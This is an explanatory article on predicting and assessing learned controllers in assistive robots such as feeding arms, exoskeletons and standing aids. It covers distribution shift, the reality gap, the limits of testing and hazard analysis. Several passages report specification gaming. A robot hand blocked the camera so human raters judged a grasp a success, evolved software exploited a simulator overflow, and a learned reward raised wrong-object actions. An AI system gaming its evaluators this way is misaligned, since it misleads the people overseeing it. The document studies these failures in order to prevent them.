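# Predicting and assessing the behaviour of learned controllers in assistive robots

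## Assistive robots and how their controllers are learned

An assistive robot helps a person with a daily, clinical or bodily task. Many of these robots touch the person they help. A feeding arm carries food from a plate to the user's mouth. A dressing arm holds a garment open or pulls a sleeve over a hand, and the two-armed robot in *Wearing A Coat* (2026) helps a person into a coat. Lifting and standing aids support part of a person's weight as they get up from a chair or move to another seat. A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame, worn by the user, that adds force at a joint. A powered prosthesis replaces a missing limb. Prompting robots can help without touch, for example by reminding a person to take a pill or talking them through an exercise.

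Definitions of "assistive robot" vary. Meng and Lee (2006), in *Design Issues for Assistive Robotics for the Elderly*, apply the term only to machines that cooperate with the user through physical activity, which excludes pill reminders. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024), in *Physically Assistive Robots*, a review of 87 papers, separate physically assistive robots from socially assistive ones, which help through social interaction. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) includes physical, mental and social help. The broader definition suits a discussion of safety because a robot can injure someone without touching them, for example by prompting them to take the wrong pill.

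### The control loop

All of these machines run in a loop. Sensors take a reading, a controller running on a computer turns the reading into an action, motors carry out the action, and the sensors read again.

A robotic feeding arm, for example, brings a spoon to the mouth of a person who cannot lift their arms. A camera tracks the position of the mouth, and a sensor at the wrist measures the force on the spoon. The controller uses these readings to compute a small movement and the arm makes it, but the mouth may have moved by the next reading. Each action also changes the next sensor readings, so an early error can shrink or grow over later steps.

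In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) describe a control loop that runs 50 times a second. On each pass, the controller receives 18 numbers: the angle and turning speed of each hip at three recent moments, and the last three commands to each motor. It returns two numbers, one per hip, which set how hard the motors push and in which direction. The inputs include no measure of fatigue, pain or foot contact.

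An engineer can write a controller by hand as a set of rules, such as "Stop if the force on the spoon exceeds a set limit." Anyone can read this rule, work out when it will act, and test it just below and just above the limit. A learned controller, which researchers also call a policy, gets its rules from training or evolution. It is usually a neural network, which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this for several layers. The exoskeleton's network has two layers of 128 and 64 units between input and output, with about 10,800 adjustable numbers in total. That is tiny by current standards, but an engineer who printed them all would still find no line that covers a stumble, because the response to a stumble depends on thousands of weights at once.

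Robots often combine programmed and learned parts. Yuan and colleagues ran their network with a software torque limit, an emergency stop and an operator watching. A run-time limit is a separate check that blocks, alters or stops the learned controller's action while the robot is working.

### Four ways to make a learned controller

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a score, called the reward (or, more generally, the objective), and an algorithm adjusts the weights over many attempts so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. The designer also chooses the inputs, the permitted actions and the training setting, but the training process determines how the robot does the task. If the reward for a feeding arm counts food delivered and subtracts force on the face, the spoon's speed, its angle and the side it comes from will be whatever scored well in training.

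The reward for the exoskeleton that Yuan and colleagues tested on people is short enough to write out. Leaving aside a floor on the first term, it is

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{\dot E}{150\ \text{W}}\right) - 0.2\,\lVert \Delta a\rVert^2 - \lVert \Delta^2 a\rVert^2 - 0.01\,\lVert a\rVert^2 + 0.02\,r_{\text{human}}$$

Here $\dot E$ is the rate at which the hip muscles of a simulated person burn energy, and $a$ is the command to the motors. The terms with $\Delta$ penalise jerky changes in that command, the next term penalises large commands, and $r_{\text{human}}$ is the simulated person's own score for a steady gait. No term sets when in the stride the motors should push, so the controller learned that timing in training.

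Small changes to the reward can affect how much a controller helps. Yuan and colleagues also trained a version whose reward included the mechanical power that the motors put into the hip's movement, a plausible stand-in for helpfulness. In simulation, the leg muscles they analysed used 8.8% less energy with that term and 13.8% less without it. Some of the gap may come from extra training, because the controller without the term started from the other's final weights.

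A reinforcement learning controller has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) argue that this is intolerable close to a human in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, a position paper about factory robots that learn new tasks beside people. Designers therefore tend to train controllers in simulation and accept a reality gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the physical robot. The related hip controller in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) also learned entirely in simulation, then ran on different wearers without individual calibration.

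Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of a score. The designer collects recordings of the task that pair sensor readings with the actions that followed, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives similar actions for similar readings. For a feeding arm, a carer might guide the arm through many spoonfuls. *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2026) uses a compact form of imitation, in which equations fitted to a demonstrated movement generate the scooping and feeding paths. The designer specifies the examples, but the training process determines what the network does in situations that fall between or outside them.

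The choice of demonstrations can leave gaps in what a controller learns. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train a robot that puts its arms under a seated person's armpits and helps them stand. A programmed controller with access to the simulated person's exact pose produced the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only the successful ones, 957 for the standing task. The learned controller used only camera data and the robot's own joint positions. In simulation it completed 95.7% of the standing tasks, and a related controller completed 74.0% of a harder task, which was to lift a person and carry them a short way. Ban and colleagues suspect that some failures arose because the demonstrations contained few recoveries from early mistakes, as one would expect when only successful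 demonstrations are kept.

A safe demonstration does not guarantee that the learned movement is safe. Eder and colleagues cite a robot that learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstrator. Its hand moved quite differently from the demonstrator's because its hand and grip were different. A safety assessment of the demonstrated movement may therefore not hold for the learned one.

Artificial evolution starts with a population of candidate controllers, often with random weights. A program runs each one through a whole trial and gives it a score, called its fitness. The program discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations to produce an evolved controller. The designer chooses the fitness measure, the trial conditions and the features that may vary. Evolution then sets the weights and, in some versions, the wiring of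 the network. Typically only the total for the trial counts, so individual movements are not scored. Suppose the fitness for a feeding arm were spoonfuls delivered minus spills over a hundred simulated meals. A controller that steadied the user's head by pressing on it with the spoon would score well, because the fitness does not measure pressure.

The newest way to build a learned controller starts with a general-purpose model, a large AI model already trained on text, images and often robot data. Developers can use the model as a planner, which takes an instruction and a camera image and returns a list of steps for other controllers to carry out. Or they can train it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs movements directly. They specify the instructions, the added robot data and the set of skills the model may call on. The controller also inherits what the model learned earlier,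 and a robot maker who licenses the model may know little about that earlier training.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, picture such machines in a care home in 2036, making beds and handing coffee to frail residents. They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, and most might be harmless, but it shows why a success rate that looks excellent in a laboratory can be too low for a care home.

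### Distribution shift

Suppose the feeding arm learned from people who sat still, faced forward and opened their mouths as the spoon came near. Its first user in a care home turns to answer a neighbour, and she coughs when the spoon is two centimetres from her lips. She also has a tremor that moves her head several times a second, and nobody in the training data had one.

The network will return an action in each case, because it computes an output for any input. The action may be good, but it was never tested in training, and an ordinary network doesn't indicate whether a reading is familiar. The difference between the situations a controller was trained on and those it encounters in use is called distribution shift. The cough lasts only a second, but the tremor is present at every meal, so the unfamiliar case is the normal one for this user. A good average over many users could hide that.

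Shift can also develop after delivery. An illness progresses, or a new wheelchair puts the user's head at a different height. Users also adapt to the robot. A person may learn to lean towards the spoon, for example, and the arm must then respond to a movement that its own behaviour caused. Yuan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with exoskeletons, where designers tune the controller while the wearer is still adjusting to it.

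Ban and colleagues measured one kind of shift by training a version of the standing aid only with simulated people of full strength, then testing it on simulated people whose strength ranged from full down to a quarter. It succeeded in 90.3% of cases, compared with 95.7% for the version trained on both extremes. The gap is modest, and the first version's score varied by about 7 points between batches of trials. A version trained only on the weakest people succeeded in 94.0% of cases, so practice with frail users may carry over to stronger ones better than the reverse. These tests covered only differences in strength, which the researchers had anticipated.

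### The position of the assisted user

Factories long avoided most of these questions by fencing robots off from people. As Eder and colleagues explain, engineers assured safety by showing that the barrier kept people out, which is usually far easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. A feeding arm can't be fenced off from its user because it has to make contact with the user's mouth. In its safety standard for personal care robots, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) recognised that such robots require physical contact. It also warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for collisions.

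Meng and Lee rank assistive devices by their contact with the user, from level 0 (a medication monitor, which only communicates) to level 3 (a powered walking aid or robotic wheelchair, which is in almost constant contact with the user's body). A feeding arm seems to fall between level 2, where robots fetch and hand over objects, and level 3. They add that robots in a disorderly home need adaptability far more than the precision that industrial robots offer, along with repetition, in an orderly workplace.

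A factory worker can step back from an approaching robot arm, but the person in the feeding example cannot push the spoon away and may be unable to speak with it in her mouth. Nanavati and colleagues report that users want full control to stop such a robot at any time, for instance with an accessible emergency button. She would need a button she can work without her arms. Stopping the robot can also cause harm, because a halt that would be cautious on an assembly line can leave a weak person half out of a chair. Ban and colleagues reran 60 successful simulated lifts and halted the robot's lifting partway, when the person had risen about 15 centimetres on average. The person did not manage to stand in any of the 60 reruns.

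Users also differ greatly. Compared with wearing it switched off, the exoskeleton reduced the energy used to walk by 7.2% for one participant and 27.7% for another. All eight participants were healthy adults aged 18 to 44, and all used the same controller. People with different impairments would presumably vary more. According to *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), robots for many body shapes and disabilities are hard to build partly because evaluating them on a large range of people is difficult and costly.

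### Hazard, harm and risk; verification and validation

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For example, a spoon that keeps moving while the user's head is turned is a hazard because it could cause harm such as a cut lip. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much the person is exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether the harm can be avoided or limited.

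That last element accounts for the user's position. If the same arm, with the same controller and the same rate of stray movements, is placed in front of someone who can lean back and someone who cannot, the second person is at higher risk. A risk estimate therefore applies to a robot together with its user. In this vocabulary, "safe" means free of intolerable risk, and some risk always remains.

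Verification means checking whether the robot meets its specification. If the specification caps the spoon's speed near the face and its force on the lips, engineers can measure both. The ISO technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 gives test methods for verifying that a personal care robot complies with its standard, including tests of stability, endurance and the reliability of autonomous decisions. Validation means checking whether the robot serves its user safely in the way she will actually use it. An arm could pass every speed and force test and still fail validation if it offers the next spoonful before a person who swallows slowly has finished the last.

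A high score on a learned controller's objective shows that it succeeds at what the designer chose to score, which may be neither what the specification requires nor what the user needs. Nanavati and colleagues find a similar problem in how researchers evaluate assistive robots. Many researchers assume that users want the robot to do well on the quantity being measured, but earlier studies found that users do not always want this.

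## Why designers cannot foresee every action of a learned controller

Programmed robots usually surprise their makers because of a mistake in the code, but a learned controller can do so even when the code, the training and the hardware all work as intended. This has six causes, which are worth distinguishing because a maker can remove some of them (by freezing the weights before sale, for instance) and still face the others.

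### The designer states an objective, not the behaviour

Many different behaviours may score highly on an objective, and the designer will have imagined only a few of them. The training algorithm does not favour those few, and tends to find whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to reach from its starting point.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw unforeseen behaviour when they evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. In the well-known solution, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the robot steers smoothly to the light. Some of the evolved robots spun towards it in loops instead, and others reversed into it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain that evolution was much more likely to find spinning because a very large range of weights produces it, while the smooth approach needs a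 delicate balance. The spinning robots also worked at higher motor speeds and coped better with differences in hardware. An unforeseen behaviour can therefore be a good one, although it would still cause problems in a room arranged for a robot that moves in smooth curves.

The collection contains 32 accounts by the researchers themselves. In two of them, a robot did something its designers had thought its body could not do.

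Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they first evolved a large library of gaits in simulation. The program searched separately for the fastest gait at each combination of foot-contact times, meaning the percentage of time each foot touched the ground. For the combination with 0% for all six feet, it found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team had expected that entry to stay empty, since a robot that never puts a foot down presumably cannot walk.

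In the other account, researchers wanted to evolve controllers for a robot arm that would move a small box on a table to as many different places as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could neither open nor close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Evolution instead produced controllers that struck the box at just the right angle to force the fingers apart, which left the box firmly gripped. The arm could then carry it to a wide range of positions.

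Lehman and colleagues class the elbow walk as a valid solution that went beyond expectations, and the gripper as a case where evolution exposed a fault or loophole in the set-up. They don't attribute either to a badly specified objective. In both cases, the problem was an unchecked assumption about the robot's body. A maker who locks a feeding arm's gripper so that it can't pinch anyone relies on a similar assumption. The collection also includes an arm whose main motor did not work because of a fault in a modified simulator. The evolved controllers still reached their targets by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. That movement would be a serious hazard next to someone's face.

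Reinforcement learning produces similar results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the evolution collection, describes a simulated humanoid from 2024. The researchers removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low, and asked for gaits at every level of foot contact. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The algorithms in both this case and the elbow walk are designed to search for varied behaviours, including ones the researchers consider impossible. Training for speed alone might never have produced either gait.

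These stories cannot show how often such surprises happen. The organisers of the evolution collection asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues propose surveys to measure how common surprise is, yet they also conclude from the number and diversity of their examples that it is common. They know the field and may well be right, but selected anecdotes are weak evidence for that conclusion.

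*CriticHack* (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to open a drawer in a scene where it could also open the wrong object. At the start, the controller succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. The experimenters then trained it further with different rewards. When the reward came from a learned model that scores the robot's performance from images, both success and wrong-object failures rose. When it came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures did not change. The task, layout and training algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference. The result held in three further training runs per reward and with a second learned reward model.

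Judged by its success rate alone, the robot would have seemed to be improving. If the task had been to fetch a bottle of pills, the same training could have made the robot bring both the right bottle and the wrong one more often.

A controller trained on human judgements can still act in ways its designers did not foresee. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to a successful grasp. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. Carers who rate clips of a feeding arm filmed from one camera angle could be misled in the same way.

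Designers often respond to unwanted behaviour by adding terms to the objective. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), rewards for walking humanoids have often had 20 or more terms, which makes them hard to tune and often makes training brittle. Each added term addresses a problem that someone has already thought of. Dharna and colleagues advise distrusting a new objective even after extensive experiments, and write that most experienced developers expect a reward function to have loopholes.

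Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, call this way of working second-order engineering, in which people build a system and that system builds the robot. They study robots whose bodies reproduce and evolve in the physical world. Care homes have nothing like this, so their worry about uncontrolled multiplication does not apply there, but their worry about maladaptation does. Selection depends only on how well the robot does the task, so it can favour a feature that helps with the task but harms people.

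### More situations than anyone can test

A designer who cannot deduce the behaviour from the objective also cannot practically test the finished controller in every situation. Even a robot with only ten sensors, with each reading rounded to one of ten levels, has $10^{10}$, or ten billion, possible combinations of readings. At one test a second, testing them all would take about 317 years.

A computer can run a small network much faster than that. At a million tests a second, it would finish in under three hours and could print the controller's action for every combination. (This assumes that the controller has no memory, so that its action depends only on the current reading.) But a list of single actions doesn't tell the designer what they add up to over a meal. For that, the tests have to cover sequences of readings, and the number of sequences of length $k$ is

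$$N = (10^{10})^k$$

For just two consecutive readings, $N$ is $10^{20}$, and testing every possibility at a million a second would take about 3.2 million years. The hip exoskeleton's controller takes 50 readings a second. With a camera, even single readings are too numerous to test, because a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has more than $10^{24{,}000}$ possible versions.

These figures overstate the work because most combinations never occur. A spoon can't be at the mouth and on the plate at once, and nearly all of those pictures would look like static. But nobody has a list of the combinations that do occur, and the ones produced by a user with an unusual tremor or posture are among the easiest to leave out.

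A programmed controller with ten sensors has just as many combinations of readings, but engineers can test it because its written rules sort situations into groups. If one of the ten sensors measures force, the rule "Stop if the force is at the top level" determines the controller's action for a billion combinations at once. The number of combinations is an obstacle only when engineers can't find such groups, and they are hard to find in a learned controller.

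### Weights that anyone can read and nobody can interpret

In *The responsibility gap*, an article about who is to blame when learning machines cause harm, Matthias (2004) compares neural networks with older expert systems. An engineer can inspect and correct an expert system's facts and rules, but can find out what a network has learned only by giving it test patterns and observing its output.

Matthias adds that nobody can see what information is missing from a network either, which may matter more for safety. If a programmed feeding arm has no rule for coughing, engineers can find the gap by searching the code before anyone uses the arm, but they cannot find such a gap by searching a learned controller's weights.

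Small changes in a reading can also produce large changes in the action. Let $x$ be the sideways position of the mouth in metres, and let two units in a row set the arm's sideways speed $v$, from $-1$ (full speed left) to $1$ (full speed right):

$$v = \tanh\bigl(20\,\tanh(200x - 30)\bigr)$$

The tanh curve flattens out at $-1$ and $1$. $v$ is almost exactly $-1$ when the mouth is at 0.149 metres and almost exactly $1$ when it is at 0.151 metres. A tremor or an error in the camera's estimate could cause this two-millimetre shift, which sends the arm the other way at full speed.

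Programmed rules can also jump like this, but the engineer who wrote the rule knows where. A jump is easy to find in a network of two units. In the exoskeleton's much larger network, any steep regions would depend on combinations of 18 readings, and tests on either side of a narrow region would miss it. Training can discourage jumps. For example, the exoskeleton's reward penalised jerky motor commands, which makes abrupt changes less likely in situations like those in training, but not necessarily in others.

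Larger models have this problem too. *WMPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for general-purpose robot-control models, notes that existing models of this type mostly learn by imitation and are brittle in states outside their training data. It presents this as background and does not measure it.

### The reality gap

Everything so far would apply even if the robot lived in a simulator. The reality gap opens when the controller moves to a physical machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey, use the term more narrowly, for the difference between the simulated and the real environment. They call the effect on a controller's score the performance gap:

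$$G_{\text{perf}} = \lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \rvert$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller and $J$ is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less.

A robot can behave differently in simulation and in reality even when the performance gap between them is small. For example, a feeding arm might lose five points in simulation for spilling soup and five points in reality for pressing on the user's lip. The performance gap would be zero, even though the arm never pressed on the lip in simulation.

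Aljalbout and colleagues list several mismatches between simulation and reality that matter for robots that touch people. Simulators usually treat bodies as rigid, although real objects deform and robot arms bend under load. To save computing time, they reduce contact between surfaces to a few points with simplified friction. They rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load and with age. The motors may therefore deliver less force than they did in simulation, and a standing aid could lift too weakly when the user most needs support. Real joints also wear. Simulated people typically follow set patterns of movement, with basic reactions to the robot.

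Training can make such errors worse than random noise, because it favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable, and it scored better when it put less stress on the aircraft and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously soon. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress, although the same commands would have put extreme stress on a real aircraft and its pilot.

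Newer simulators can fail like this too. Some are neural networks that have learned to imitate an environment. Dharna and colleagues describe one built in 2018 to imitate the video game Doom. In it, a controller found a way of moving that made the monsters' fireballs fade out before they formed, which doesn't happen in the real game. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot for learning experiments, reports a behaviour that earned a high reward in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce.

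Even a controller trained on the physical robot can come to depend on one particular machine in one particular room. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart, and reached a perfect solution after 5,000 generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit worked only at the temperatures in that laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. A feeding controller trained on a prototype arm might depend on a slightly loose joint that no production arm has. The machine may also change as it learns. The robot in *The Open Ant* gradually wore holes in its feet.

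Transfer from simulation still often works. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, because a controller can succeed if it tolerates the differences. Designers can build that tolerance by randomly varying the simulator's settings during training. The hip exoskeletons described earlier are an encouraging example. But designers can't determine the size of the gap between simulation and reality without running the physical machine.

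### Robot and person respond to each other

A simulator could model every joint and battery correctly and still model the user incorrectly. Aljalbout and colleagues describe human behaviour as complex, context-dependent and often irrational, and warn that a controller may exploit wrong assumptions about it.

The difficulty remains even with a very simple user. Suppose that the spoon is 1 centimetre to one side of the mouth, and that at each step the robot moves sideways by 1.2 times the gap it last measured. If the user keeps still, this works. The gap shrinks to 0.2 centimetres on the other side, then to 0.04, and so on. Now suppose that the user tries to help. At each step she moves her head by the whole of the gap she last saw, which would bring her straight to a spoon that stayed still. When both move at once, the gap $g$ changes like this:

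$$g_{t+1} = g_t - 1.2\,g_t - g_t = -1.2\,g_t$$

The gap between the spoon and the mouth now grows by a fifth at every step, switching sides each time, and exceeds 6 centimetres after ten steps. Neither the robot's behaviour nor the user's would have caused this alone. A real user would notice the problem after two or three swings and do something else, such as pull back or hold still, which would change the robot's readings again. The designer would therefore have to predict the user's actions in order to predict the robot's over a meal.

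Some researchers let a simulated person adapt alongside the robot during training, as in the hip exoskeleton study. The two may adapt so closely to each other that the robot works poorly with anyone else. Dharna and colleagues describe a loosely related failure in which they trained two robot controllers together with a third program that varied the resistance in the robots' joints. The third program's score depended on the difference between the two controllers' results. It appeared to distinguish the controllers, and it made the task easy for one and hard for the other. The researchers did not fully establish how it did this. In a comparable way, a simulated person trained with a feeding arm might learn to open her mouth in response to a small twitch of the arm that a real user would ignore. Researchers can also search for human movements that make a controller fail, but only among the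 movements that their simulated person can make.

### Learning after delivery

The causes described so far apply even to a controller whose weights stay fixed after training. Some controllers keep learning during use, so the controller running is no longer the one the maker tested.

Matthias illustrates this with lifts in a high-rise office building. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, a learning system can leave idle lifts there, then return to its earlier pattern afterwards. In his example, the system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings in response to traffic in that building. It might be possible to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but the proof would not show how long a particular passenger will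 wait before then. Matthias argues that because the system learns by trial and error, errors are a necessary part of how it works and not simply product flaws.

Another of Matthias's examples is closer to home care. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change its gait to perform better. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a child. The lifts and the dog are thought experiments, although he notes that adaptive lifts were already in regular use. An assistive robot could have the same problem in a less obvious way. For example, a feeding arm that has adapted for a month to a resident who leans to the left may be badly adjusted for the next person it feeds.

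In Matthias's account, the designer of a machine that learns in use hands part of the control over it to its environment, which here means the people who use it. Unlike most of the other causes, the maker can avoid this one by fixing the weights before delivery and sending out changes only after new tests, but the robot then won't adapt as its user's illness progresses. A maker who allows learning in use may have separate legal duties.

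### Is prediction impossible in principle?

Matthias claims that the maker or operator of a learning machine is "in principle not capable of predicting" what it will do. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, written or implicit, that specifies how it will react, and this gives the operator control. If the machine departs from its specification, the maker is to blame. With a learning machine, he argues, neither the maker nor the operator knows enough about its reactions to have control, so neither can fairly be blamed. He calls this a responsibility gap.

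Designers can, in principle, foresee what a controller with fixed weights will do in response to any particular sensor reading. Most such networks are deterministic, or can run in a deterministic mode, so the same reading always gives the same action, and the designers can find that action by running the network. A controller that picks its actions partly at random is only a little harder to predict, because the designers can compute the probability of each action.

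In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) make a weaker claim about neural networks and evolved robots that stands up better. They say that an observer who knows the whole design still cannot fully explain a network's behaviour, or predict it "without exact computation", so prediction by running the network remains possible. They attribute the surprise to the gap between how engineers describe the design, in terms of sensor readings, weights and motor commands, and how observers describe what the robot does, in terms such as "avoids obstacles" or "follows the wall". The objective is usually written in the observers' terms, and no one can easily trace how the one description leads to the other.

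Lehman and colleagues appeal to a well-known result in computer science that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. The result covers programs in general, including ones that may never stop. A network like the exoskeleton's stops after a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so the result does not prevent designers from finding its next action. Designers cannot foresee every action because there are too many possible sensor readings to try them all, and there is no shortcut for working out the actions from the weights.

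The maker doesn't have the future sensor readings, because they depend on the physical machine and on a person who is reacting to it. The same is true when the controller learns in use. An engineer with a full record of its experience, including any random numbers it drew, could recompute every change in its weights, but only afterwards. Matthias's claim is therefore more convincing as a claim about the world the controller will encounter than as a claim about the network.

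### Actions, failure rates and limits

"Predict" can mean at least three things, and the case against prediction is much stronger for some of them than for others.

Predicting a learned controller's behaviour can mean saying in advance what the robot will do at each moment. The six causes rule this out for a whole period of use with a real person, though not for a single given sensor reading. Safety decisions usually don't need this much detail, and nobody can list every movement a human carer will make either.

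Predicting a robot's behaviour can also mean estimating how often it will fail. Matthias concedes in a footnote that statistical prediction is possible, for example that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he dismisses such facts because they don't guarantee against errors. That may be fair for his question of whom to blame for one particular accident, but a failure rate is among the most useful things to know when deciding whether to put a robot beside a frail person. Eiben and colleagues make a similar point about evolving robots. They consider detailed prediction of real-world evolution out of reach at present, but note that weather and epidemic models are useful without being right in every detail.

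Failure rates take a lot of testing to establish. If a robot fails with probability $p$ on each movement, and the movements are independent, the chance of $n$ movements without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $p$ needs this chance to be 5% or less, which works out at about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 movements, the robot must complete about 30,000 without any failure. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would finish this test in three days, but it could still fail about once a day in use. For a claim of one in a million, the test would take 300 days. The real requirement is higher because the movements within a meal are not independent. For example, a user who sits awkwardly affects all of them. The estimate also holds only for people and conditions like those in the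 test, and only while the controller's weights stay the same.

Designers can know how often a learned controller fails without knowing what it does when it fails. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors at night. Tests show that it removes 72% of the items it finds. The client is delighted, but the engineer still has no idea why the robot moves as it does. If it leaves the other 28% on the floor, the success rate may be all anyone needs to know. With a robot that gives people their medicine, it matters a great deal whether the failures are late doses or wrong ones.

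Designers have some control over the kinds of failure that occur, even when they can't foresee individual failures. Matthias gives the example of a learning system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its makers designed it to miss cancers very rarely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. They could not have said which patients it would misdiagnose, but they knew its errors would tend to be false alarms.

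Finally, to predict can mean to guarantee that the robot will stay within certain limits. Engineers can do this without knowing what the controller will do within them. If the last step before the motors caps every speed command at 5 centimetres a second, no faster command will reach the motors, regardless of the controller's weights or what the user does. Engineers can sometimes also prove bounds on a network's own output.

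Ronald and Sipper distinguish *unsurprise*, which classical engineering aims for, from *unsurprising surprise*, which stays within well-defined bounds, and *surprising surprise*, which takes the observer completely aback. A feeding arm that approaches slowly and gently but from an odd angle would be an unsurprising surprise. Ronald and Sipper accept such surprises in order to get machines that do things people can't fully specify. But they insist on extremely rigorous tests before sale, because the methods used to build these machines lack the well-understood theory that engineers use to judge how far to trust a conventional design.

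A limit restricts only the quantity it applies to, so someone has to think of a harm before anyone can set the right limit to prevent it. The motors of the arm with the disabled gripper never opened its fingers, as the restriction required, but the arm still picked up the box. A spoon that stays under a speed cap can still press on a lip, and an arm can offer food to someone who is still coughing without exceeding a cap on force.

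## Finding hazards at the design stage

Hazard analysis is an organised way to anticipate harms, so that designers know which limits and checks a robot needs. A team writes down each step that the robot and the people around it should follow, asks what they might do instead, and works out who could get hurt. The team needs only a description of the robot, so it can do this while the design is still easy to change.

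### Guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from chemical processing and similar industries. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes how a team lists the quantities that matter in each part of the plant and pairs each with guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. "Temperature" with "more" means a vessel gets too hot, and "flow" with "reverse" means liquid runs backwards. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and further action. The guide words only prompt people to imagine cases they might otherwise miss.

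The right quantities are harder to list for a robot that helps a person. Force and speed can be too high or too low, but "the user is ready for the next spoonful" is not a quantity. Versions of HAZOP for robots therefore start from a description of the task.

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) follows the information that passes between the parts of a computer system and uses five guide words. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapts these words to the services that a robot performs. Omission means that the robot does not perform a service when it should, and commission means that it performs one without a valid trigger. Early and late mean that it performs a service too soon or too late, either by the clock or in the order of events. Value means that the information or the physical output is wrong,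 as with a misread sensor or too much force.

Suppose the description of a feeding arm includes this step: "When the user faces forward and opens her mouth, the arm brings one spoonful to her lips, waits for her to take it, and withdraws." For an arm with a learned controller, the team might fill in the table like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
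| Omission | The spoon never comes | She has a tremor that nobody in the training data had, and the controller does not respond to her open mouth | Hunger, or a fall if she leans out to reach the food | Call a carer after a set wait |
| Commission | The spoon comes when she does not want food | The controller responds to a yawn | Struck teeth, choking | Require a separate signal, such as a switch that she presses with her head |
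| Early | The next spoonful comes before she has swallowed | People in the training data swallowed faster | Choking | Set a minimum time between spoonfuls for each user |
| Late | The spoon stops too late when she turns her head | Slow image processing | Cut lip | Stop if the newest camera reading is too old |
| Value | The spoon goes in too far or presses too hard | The camera misjudges the distance to her mouth | Gagging, bruised gums | Cap the force and the distance past the lips |

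The causes in the first three rows are all ways a user can differ from the people in the training data, and none involves a fault. A team that looks only for faults such as broken cameras and loose cables would miss these causes, so it needs a member who knows what data or simulated people the developers used for training.

### Control loops and unsafe actions

Nancy Leveson developed STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) for accidents that happen while every component works correctly. Such accidents can occur because software, machines and people act on wrong assumptions about each other.

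An STPA team begins by drawing a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. In the feeding example, a carer starts, pauses and resumes the arm from a tablet. The controller moves the spoon, and the user can stop it with her head switch. The controller receives data from the camera and the force sensor, and the carer gets information from the tablet's screen.

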